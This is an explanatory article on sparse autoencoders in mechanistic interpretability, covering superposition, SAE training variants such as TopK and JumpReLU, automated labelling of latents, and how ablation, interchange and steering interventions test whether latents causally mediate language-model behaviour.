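# Sparse Autoencoder Features as Candidate Causal Mediators in Neural Networks

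## What is a causal mediator, and why look beyond neurons?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a very large set. People can often name what such a direction responds to, for example the past tense or the country a city lies in. SAEs have therefore become a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its output. Researchers would like to treat the learned directions as causal mediators, internal variables through which an input affects the output. But SAEs are trained only to reconstruct activity accurately from a few directions, whether or not the larger network uses those directions, so researchers have to test each candidate separately.

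### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, for each token position. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, write this as

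h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) stands for the vectors after layer ℓ. The vector at any depth is thus the token's initial embedding plus everything the attention blocks and MLPs have added so far. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts it into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

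An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one token position. A neuron is a single coordinate of such a vector, though papers differ on which vectors count. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey in *Computational Linguistics*, uses the word for any coordinate. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves it for coordinates that the architecture singles out. The clearest example is inside the MLP, which multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to get its output. The numbers between the two multiplications are neurons in this stricter sense, but the numbers in the output are not, because no operation there treats one coordinate differently from a mixture of several.

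### Mediators and the indirect effect

Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics, and a 2020 study by Vig and colleagues made it popular for language models. It starts with an input x, an output, and a mediator z somewhere between them. The mediator can be a neuron, a whole layer or anything else that the network computes on the way. The experimenter also picks a measure m of the output. On a normal run z takes its natural value z₁. The experimenter then runs the model on the same input but forces z to another value, z₂. The indirect effect is the difference:

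IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

The "do" marks a value the experimenter imposes. Mueller and colleagues also subtract in the opposite order, which only flips the sign.

Suppose a model must continue "The letters on the desk" with "are" or "is". The measure m is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". On a normal run it is 2.0, which makes "are" about 7.4 times as probable as "is". The experimenter also runs the model on "The letter on the desk", records the value of one component at the final token, and then reruns the first sentence with that value patched in. The logit difference falls from 2.0 to 0.5, so the indirect effect is 1.5. The component evidently carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural, but it doesn't fully determine the model's choice, because "are" is still about 1.6 times as probable as "is".

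Suppose that the singular sentence, run normally, gives −2.0. Changing the whole input then shifts the measure by 4.0, which is the total effect. The individual effects of the other components need not add up to the remaining 2.5. For instance, when an experimenter disables one attention head, later heads sometimes compensate.

The result also depends on the choice of z₂. A value from a matched sentence isolates whatever differs between the two sentences. Setting z to zero or to its average removes everything z carried, relevant or not. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Zeroing it may well make "is" less probable after a sentence about a dog, although the neuron plays no general role in grammatical agreement.

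### From layers to neurons

Any part of the network can serve as z, so a researcher has to choose. Mueller and colleagues judge a mediator type by four criteria: sparsity (whether it involves only a small part of the network), generality (whether the explanation holds over many inputs), selectivity (whether it covers the target phenomenon and little else), and faithfulness (whether it accurately reflects the original model). If the aim is an explanation, people must also be able to understand it.

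Whole layers are the easiest to search because there are so few. But they are close to useless for explanation, since everything the model computes passes through them. If an experimenter replaces a layer's entire output with its value on another prompt, the model gives the other prompt's answer, so the indirect effect equals the total effect whatever the layer does. Layers are more useful for rough localisation, such as finding where to edit a stored fact.

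Attention heads and neurons are finer units, but still few enough to list. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 MLP neurons and 234 coarser components. An exhaustive search needs one patched run per candidate and prompt, which is trivial for the coarser components but slow for the neurons. A gradient-based estimate, called attribution, scores all neurons in a single forward and backward pass, but less accurately. Testing every possible set of neurons is infeasible, because the number of sets in Gemma-2-2B has about 72,000 digits.

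The bigger problem with heads and neurons is that they are hard to interpret. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds strongly to unrelated concepts and changing it affects behaviour connected with each of them. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire on themes as unrelated as poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 describe the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. A short description captured more than half of a neuron's variance in only 5,203 cases, under 2%. Some of those failures may be due to the limits of GPT-4, which newer models far surpass. Still, polysemanticity is a particular problem for mediation analysis, because patching a polysemantic neuron can produce a large indirect effect without showing which of its concepts was responsible.

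### Superposition

The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a toy network to compress five variables, standing in for concepts, into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. When the variables were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. It stored more of them, in overlapping directions, when the variables were sparse (mostly zero). The overlap causes interference, because one active variable looks like slight activity in its neighbours. This seldom matters when variables are sparse, and the ReLU can filter out much of the interference.

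Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through an even smaller case by hand in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two concepts, f₁ and f₂, are each present (1) with probability p and absent (0) otherwise, independently of each other. A single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores both. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, unless both concepts are present, in which case they cancel and both look absent. At p = 0.05 that happens once in 400 inputs, and this readout explains about 95% of each concept's variance. A linear readout explains at most half, however rare the concepts are.

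Large models have far more room for this because, as *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Some overlap is still unavoidable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which has to score over 128,000 tokens from a vector of 4,096 numbers. This example concerns the model's output step and does not prove that the intermediate layers store concepts in the same way. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results would apply to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still consider superposition a hypothesis.

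A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues imagine two concepts stored along two neurons at right angles, then rotate the arrangement by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both concepts, but the concepts' directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. The remedy for someone looking for mediators is the same with or without superposition, because in both cases the concept lies along a direction that mixes several neurons.

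### How bad are neurons, really?

Recent results have weakened the case against neurons. Mueller and colleagues say that SAE directions reproduce a model's behaviour more faithfully than neurons do, and with fewer components. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons. They used the activations inside the MLP instead, which reduced the number of components needed for a subject–verb agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B by a factor of about 100. When they also used a better attribution method, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, putting neurons on par with SAEs.

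In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched the same model for groups of neurons that work together across many prompts. One group of six promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Removing the six drastically changed the model's predictions on most such prompts. In another test, they kept the six, plus four general neurons that rank among the most important on more than 20% of all prompts, and removed all the other MLP neurons in those six layers. Most predictions stayed nearly intact. But such cases are a minority. A group of up to 128 neurons could explain at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts.

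Neurons seem to miss fine detail. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate an MLP's computation. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as the transcoders' learned units, but over their wider range they mixed several themes. For 1,500 specific two-word phrases, the best learned unit had the phrase in its top example 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Neurons are therefore a serious baseline for any SAE study, and the argument for looking beyond them is strongest for narrow concepts.

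### Directions, subspaces and non-linear mediators

A direction is a weighted mixture of neurons. Its value on a given input is

α·hᵢ + β·hⱼ + … + b

where hᵢ and hⱼ are neuron values and the weights α, β and so on stay the same for every input. Since the weights can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many directions even in a plane, and no search can try them all. A crude grid does not help much. If each weight in a vector of 4,096 numbers could only be −1, 0 or 1, the count of combinations would still have almost 2,000 digits. The weights have to come from some kind of training, and that brings its own risks: the result can vary with the random start, and the trained module may pick up something that the model itself never uses.

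Some concepts need more than one direction. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes a two-dimensional subspace. Other concepts may not be linear. Mueller and colleagues cite networks that encode information in the length of a vector, regardless of its direction. They see promise in non-linear mediators, but nobody has yet searched for them systematically.

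The table follows the survey's comparison. L is the number of layers, d is the number of neurons per layer, and f is the number of SAE latents per layer. A latent is one learned unit of an SAE. The compute estimates exclude training.

| Mediator | Cost of searching | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | About L runs | Poor, since each holds every concept at once |
| Attention heads | One run per head | Poor, almost always polysemantic |
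| Single neurons | About L × d runs, or one pass with attribution | Mixed, often polysemantic |
| Sets of neurons | Up to 2^(L × d) runs | Sometimes better than single neurons |
| Directions | Infinitely many; with an SAE, L × f runs or one pass with attribution | Usually good |
| Subspaces | Infinitely many; about L runs after supervised training | Good if the hypothesis is right |
| Non-linear mediators | No established method | Little studied |

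### Searching with and without a hypothesis

Researchers can use training to find directions in two ways. In a supervised search, they name the concept beforehand. The simplest version is a probe, a classifier trained to predict the concept from activations. Probes produce many false positives because a direction can correlate with a concept that the model computes in some other way. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses interventions during training to learn the subspace of an activation that behaves like a specified causal variable. It requires pairs of inputs that differ only in that variable, and a full hypothesis about how the model solves the task.

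Hypotheses can be wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. Researchers trained a transformer on the board game Othello and searched it for a representation of the board in terms of black and white pieces. A later study found that the model instead tracked "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", so the label for each color changed with every move. A failed supervised search would not have pointed to that answer because, as Mueller and colleagues observe, a negative result from such a search does not show where the hypothesis went wrong.

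An SAE is trained on unlabelled activations, without a prior hypothesis, and returns a fixed number of latents, each with its own direction. This gives researchers a finite list of candidates instead of an infinite space of directions. Training is slow (the survey reports more than a day on one A100 GPU for a model of under a billion parameters), but afterwards a researcher can patch each latent in turn and measure its indirect effect. The list can still be long. When *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied SAEs to every layer of Gemma-2-2B, between 10,700 and 31,100 latents per example differed between the original and altered inputs and so received a nonzero attribution score. The list may also be incomplete or contain duplicates.

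Mueller and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to explain a behaviour, but have no firm idea of its mechanism, start with unsupervised methods such as SAEs. They also make clear that SAEs are correlational. A latent records a pattern that recurs in the activations, but the model may not use that pattern. Researchers then have to intervene on the latent to establish its causal role.

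## How does a sparse autoencoder produce candidate features?

Researchers train each SAE on activations from one place in one model. They collect these activations by running a large amount of text through the model and recording the activation for every token. The model's weights stay fixed while the SAE trains.

Researchers usually train SAEs on activations from the residual stream after a layer, the output of the MLP, or the output of the attention heads. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs at all three places in every layer of two Gemma 2 models. They left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, shuffled the remaining activations, and rescaled them so that their squared length averaged 1. Raw lengths can differ between layers by several orders of magnitude, so without rescaling, each layer would have needed its own training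 settings. They trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Storing the activations from a single place in the larger model for 8 billion tokens took about 100 tebibytes.

### Encoding and decoding

Call the activation x, a vector of n numbers. The SAE's encoder turns it into a longer vector z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

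The vector z has m entries, one for each latent, and m is much larger than n. The function f sets most of them to zero. Each latent has its own row in the matrix W_enc, which determines when it is active, and its own column in W_dec, which is its decoder direction d. The decoder's equation is therefore just a weighted sum:

x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The difference x − x̂ is the error term, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

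Researchers call m the dictionary size or width, and m/n the expansion factor. L0 is the number of latents active on a token, usually averaged over many tokens. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, have typical values. For Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, each SAE has about 65,000 latents, an expansion factor of 16. Either 50 or 100 of them are active on each token, roughly one in a thousand.

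Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) penalises codes that are not sparse, and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that each activation has only two numbers and that an SAE has three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The biases are zero. The activation (1.2, 1.6) is 2 times the third direction, but it is also 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second. Mixtures of all three also work, such as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second plus 1 times the third. All of these reconstruct the activation perfectly, so minimizing squared error does not determine which one the SAE uses.

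The oldest penalty, L1, is the sum of the absolute values in z. It is 2 for the third latent alone, 2.8 for the first two together and 2.4 for the mixture, so minimizing it favors the third latent alone.

L1 also distorts the latent's value, because the penalty grows with the size of the active latents as well as their number. With λ = 0.2 and only the third latent active at value v, the loss is (2 − v)² + 0.2v. This is smallest at v = 1.9, slightly below the correct value of 2. This underestimation is called shrinkage. Training could also reduce the penalty by lengthening the decoder direction. If it doubled the direction to (1.2, 1.6), a value of 1 would give the same reconstruction as a value of 2 does now, at half the penalty. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by keeping every direction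 at length one, and most later SAEs do the same.

The encoder also has to find the right code in a single step. Suppose its rows equal the decoder directions, as in Cunningham and colleagues' SAEs. The three latents then receive 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. A ReLU keeps all three because all are positive, and the reconstruction is (2.4, 3.2), twice as large as it should be. A bias of −1.6 would set the first two latents to zero, but it would also reduce the third from 2.0 to 0.4. Other encoder weights can do better, but a ReLU's bias still affects both whether a latent is active and how strongly.

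### How the variants enforce sparsity

SAE designs differ mostly in how they handle this problem. Early SAEs for language models combined a ReLU with the L1 penalty. They used L1 instead of L0 because L0 changes only in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient for training.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the others to zero. With k = 1, the autoencoder in the example keeps the 2.0 unchanged and reconstructs the activation exactly. TopK removes shrinkage and lets the researcher choose L0 directly, but it uses the same number of latents for every token, however much there is to describe.

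BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) kept the largest latent values across a whole batch of activations, with an average of k per activation. Some tokens then used one latent and others more than 80. The lowest counts came largely from the marker at the start of each text, where the activation holds little information. After training, they replaced the batch rule with a fixed threshold so that a latent's value would not depend on the other texts in the batch. They estimated this threshold by averaging the smallest positive value in each batch over multiple batches.

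JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values below it become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, so a threshold of 1.8 would also solve the example. The penalty is L0 itself. Neither the threshold nor L0 has a usable gradient, so training relies on an approximate one. λ controls L0 only indirectly, and finding the right setting can take several compute-intensive runs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) instead used a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the actual L0 and a chosen target.

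Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, change the reconstruction term. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a series of nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to a medical model, together with BatchTopK. Apart from a small extra term against unused latents, its loss is

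L = ‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(m)‖²

where x̂(m₁) uses only the first m₁ latents, x̂(m₂) the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The earliest latents appear in every term, which pushes them towards broad patterns and leaves the details to later ones. The aim is to stop large dictionaries from breaking a broad concept into many narrow latents. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the nesting still does not guarantee that a second training run will find the same latents.

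### Dictionary size and dead latents

Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls smoothly and predictably as the number of latents grows, and that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error. But low error alone doesn't make an SAE useful. They point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own latent, so it would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 but we would learn nothing from it.

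Many latents in a large dictionary never activate and are called dead. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it stayed at zero for 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures up to 90% of their latents were dead. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were live. A dead latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training on the ordinary loss does not update it.

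To reduce the number of dead latents, Gao and colleagues initialized each latent's encoder row as a copy of its decoder direction and added a small auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. In their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead. *Qwen-Scope* reports almost no dead latents with the same auxiliary loss.

Latents can also be active too often. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on frequent latents strong enough to eliminate every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. This is useful partly because rarer latents tend to be easier to describe.

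### How a latent gets its label

Training gives each latent a number but no description of what it responds to. Someone had to inspect the activity of latent 6159 in one of the Qwen SAEs, for example, to find that it responds to Chinese text. Because each SAE has tens of thousands of latents, researchers leave most of this work to a language model.

Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that researchers at OpenAI had developed for neurons. They collected passages on which a latent was active and asked GPT-4 to describe what the passages had in common. A language model then predicted the latent's value on other passages from the description alone. They scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

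The results were modest. For the first five latents in one dictionary, the scores were:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of personal names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

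On average, the latents still scored well above single coordinates of the residual stream and random directions, at least in the early layers. In the last layer, the advantage almost disappeared. This may be partly because the labelling model was given only the input passages, while latents in late layers are often easiest to explain by their effect on the output.

McDougall and colleagues used a simpler test. They showed a language model some passages on which the latent was active and some on which it was not, and asked it to explain the difference. The model then had to sort a shuffled list of passages into active and inactive ones. This test checks whether the explanation predicts when the latent is active, but not how strongly.

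Both scores depend heavily on the choice of passages. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the description "stop" got a high score. The description has good recall because it covers all the active cases, but poor precision because it also covers many sentences in which the unit is inactive. A test with few such sentences won't reveal the mistake. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Measuring precision properly takes a lot of compute, since a language model has to make predictions for many passages.

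A good score also doesn't show that the latent reflects anything the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar scores for a transformer with random weights. Even a perfect label describes only what activates the latent, not what the latent does. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, likewise defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

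### From small transformers to public suites

Barez and colleagues trace the method to work on sparse coding in the 1990s, when researchers looked for ways to describe data with a few elements from a large dictionary. By the early 2010s, researchers were training SAEs directly on images, and the latents responded to simple features such as edges.

In 2023 two groups applied SAEs to the activations of small language models. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Cunningham and colleagues (cited in some later papers as Huben et al., 2024) studied two models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The recognisable latents included ones for DNA sequences and legal language.

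Within a year, researchers had applied the method to commercial models. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues used it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current Anthropic model. One latent responded both to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it (Crouse, 2024, *OpenAI, Anthropic Research Reveals More About How LLMs Affect Security and Bias*). About two weeks later Gao and colleagues published their SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4.

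Outside researchers could not build on most of this, because the models were private and SAEs for large models were expensive to train. Gemma Scope changed that in August 2024. It contained more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, though Lieberum and colleagues thought that many of these probably overlapped. The project used more than a fifth of the computing power that had gone into training GPT-3. Google DeepMind and the Qwen team have since released suites for newer models:

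| Suite | Models | Latents per SAE | L0 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | Several settings | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 | TopK |

Smaller releases cover other models. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* introduced SAEs for two of Meta's models, and Andy Arditi has trained BatchTopK SAEs for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* offers a Matryoshka SAE with about 131,000 latents for Gemma 4 31B. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model internals, hosts many of these collections and lets visitors search more than 50 million latents and other vectors. Researchers studying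 popular open models can therefore often download candidate features instead of training their own SAEs. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, however, Google DeepMind has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

### What the objective leaves out

The standard loss depends only on x, x̂ and z, so neither the model's output nor the effect of changing a latent enters into it. (McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their SAEs on an objective that does include the output, but this is an exception.)

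The SAE therefore treats all errors of the same size alike. If it drops a component of length 0.1, the squared error rises by only about 0.01, even if the choice of the next word depends on that component. Dropping a long component that has no effect on the rest of the model raises the squared error far more.

How well an SAE reconstructs activations is an imperfect measure of how well it preserves the model's predictions. Lieberum and colleagues found that their SAEs left a similar share of the variance unexplained at all three places in a layer, but putting the reconstructions back into the model damaged its predictions most in the residual stream. Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B at three levels of sparsity. BatchTopK reconstructed the activations better at all three, but preserved the model's predictions better only at the sparsest. When Gao and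 colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, its predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

A low loss also doesn't mean that the SAE has found the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions, some much rarer than others, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

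The two-dimensional example shows why this matters for causal claims. The penalty favored the third latent because a single value of 2 incurs a lower penalty than values of 1.2 and 1.6. It would favor the same latent even if the model's later layers used the two coordinates separately for unrelated purposes. Setting the third latent to zero would then remove both variables at once, and the SAE's code for that activation would have no active latent that represented either variable alone.

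## How is a latent tested by intervention?

A latent is part of the SAE, and the model's later layers receive only the activation vector. To intervene on a latent, a researcher therefore has to convert the change in its value into a change in that vector.

### The standard edit

Write h for the activation and ĥ for the SAE's reconstruction of it, so that the error term is e = h − ĥ. The encoder gives the chosen latent a value z, and its decoder direction is d. The researcher replaces z with z′ and leaves all other latents alone. Since the decoder computes a weighted sum, the reconstruction becomes ĥ + (z′ − z)d. Adding the error back gives

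h′ = ĥ + (z′ − z)d + e = h + (z′ − z)d

because ĥ + e is just h. The edit moves the activation along d and changes nothing else, however poor the reconstruction is.

Take the latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) again, and suppose that the activation is (1.3, 1.6). The latent has the value 2 and is the only one active. The reconstruction is then (1.2, 1.6) and the error is (0.1, 0). Ablating the latent gives

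h′ = (1.3, 1.6) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.1, 0)

so only the error is left.

If the researcher leaves out the error, the model receives (0, 0) instead of (0.1, 0). Suppose the output measure is five times the first coordinate. It is 6.5 on the normal run and 0.5 after the correct ablation, so the indirect effect is 6.0. Without the error, the output is 0 and the effect appears to be 6.5. The mistake is more obvious with an inactive latent. Setting it to zero changes nothing, but the model still receives (1.2, 1.6) instead of (1.3, 1.6), so the latent appears to have an effect of 0.5.

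Some studies leave the error out of both runs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) compares the ablated reconstruction with the intact one. In the example, this gives the correct 6.0, but only because the measure is linear. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(h₁ − 1.25), where h₁ is the first coordinate. Its value is 0.05 on the real activation and 0 on the reconstruction. Ablating the latent turns this neuron off in the original model, but comparing the reconstructions shows no effect on it.

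### Choosing the new value

The common interventions differ in what they use for z′. The values 0.5, 1 and 6 below are made up for the example.

| Intervention | New value z′ | Edited activation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | 0 | (0.1, 0) |
| Mean-ablation | The latent's average, say 0.5 | (0.4, 0.4) |
| Interchange | Its value on another prompt, say 1 | (0.7, 0.8) |
| Steering | A value the researcher picks, say 6 | (3.7, 4.8) |

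Most latents are inactive on nearly all tokens, so zero is an ordinary value for them and mean-ablation differs little from zero-ablation. For example, a latent that is active on one token in a thousand, with an average value of 2 when active, has a mean of 0.002. The choice between the two methods matters more for latents that are active most of the time, because zero is an unusual value for them.

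If a latent has the same value on both prompts, an interchange intervention does nothing, even if the model depends on that latent. A null result therefore shows only that the latent does not carry the difference between these two prompts.

Steering also works on prompts where the latent is inactive. Some researchers fix the latent's value, as in the table, and others add a constant multiple of d to the activation, which doesn't require the encoder.

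### Position, strength and output measure

A latent has a separate value at every token position, so the researcher has to choose which positions to edit. In "The letters on the desk", a latent for plural subjects might be active at "letters" but not at "desk". Ablating it only at "desk" would do nothing, even if the model relies on its value at "letters". In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ablated latents at every position except the first, but steered only at the last. Editing every position is less likely to miss an effect, but it does not show which positions produce it.

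The first position is often a special case because many models produce extremely large activations there. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounted for 97% of the variance in the middle layer's activations with the first position included and 3% without it.

The strength of an intervention matters most in steering. The effect of a small edit is roughly proportional to its size, and attribution can predict it. The effects of larger edits are harder to predict. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers sometimes multiply a latent's value by as much as 15. The latent's highest value on ordinary text is a useful reference point. If behaviour changes only at several times that value, the experiment provides little evidence about what the latent normally does.

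The output measure determines which effects the experiment can detect. Suppose an edit lowers the logits of both "are" and "is" by 3. The difference between the two logits stays the same, although both words have become much less probable relative to all other tokens. Cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model predicts the actual next token, would probably rise, but this would not show whether the edit affected grammatical agreement or damaged the model in some other way. It therefore helps to report measures of both the target behaviour and general performance.

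### What a result supports

In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about models using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An associational claim is that two things occur together. An interventional claim is that changing one thing changes the other. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence for a claim at one level does not by itself establish a claim at the next.

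Their running example is refusal. If a classifier can predict from the activations whether a model will refuse a request, the activations contain information about refusal, but the model may not use it. If editing the activations makes the model refuse more often, the edit affects refusal on the tested prompts, but it may not work against new jailbreaks, and the researcher hasn't necessarily found *the* refusal mechanism. The counterfactual question is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with.

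An SAE latent's label is evidence of association, which can differ greatly from the effect of intervening on the latent. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked latents by a statistical measure of their association with the model's answers. Ablating the top latent barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd latent raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large as the first. They chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it does not show how common such differences are.

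The four interventions in the table support different conclusions. For example, if steering a latent produces refusals, changing that latent is sufficient to produce them under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues describe this as finding a control handle. On ordinary prompts, the model may still refuse for other reasons.

Ablation comes closer to testing necessity. If the behaviour disappears, the model depended on the latent for those prompts, given everything else the model was computing. If the behaviour survives, the latent may still have contributed, because another latent can carry the same information or later layers can compensate. A successful interchange is often more informative than either, because the researcher can predict a particular new answer and check for it. It shows that the latent carries the relevant difference, but other latents may carry it too.

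None of these results shows that a latent's effects are specific unless the researcher also measures behaviour that should stay the same. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses "specific" in a different sense, to mean that a latent's concept is reliably present whenever the latent is active, and treats the latent's influence on behaviour as a separate claim. A latent can be specific in this sense and still have broad effects. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that most latents were associated with just one of the tested concepts, but that steering a single latent often changed several concepts.

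Joshi and colleagues argue that necessity is a counterfactual claim, and that patching can't establish it without a model of what stays fixed. This seems too strict for some questions. A neural network with fixed weights gives the same logits each time it runs on the same prompt, so rerunning the prompt with one latent edited shows directly what the network would have computed under that edit. It doesn't show what the network would have done if it had represented the subject as singular. Answering that question requires assuming that changing the latent amounts to changing the concept, which is often in dispute.

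They also examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could interpret roughly half of them more strongly than the evidence supported. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so it does not mean that half the findings are wrong.

### What the error term hides

Adding the reconstruction error back ensures that only the edit to the latents changes the activation, but it also leaves the error itself unedited. If the error also carries information about the concept, the model can still use that information after the researcher ablates every relevant latent. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, leaving up to 35% in the error.

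SAE reconstruction error can change a model's output more than random error of the same size. In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small by replacing activations with either their SAE reconstructions or random vectors equally far from the originals. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, as measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. For SAEs trained on the attention heads' output, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Shrinkage was not the cause, since rescaling the reconstructions to the correct length did not help.

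Later work changed the interpretation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites two follow-up studies whose baseline was a move along the difference between two randomly chosen activations, rather than in a completely random direction. With this baseline, the gap disappeared, probably because a completely random direction consists mostly of directions in which real activations hardly vary and to which the model is not very sensitive. SAE errors therefore seem to do about as much damage as other realistic changes of the same size, which is still enough to matter.

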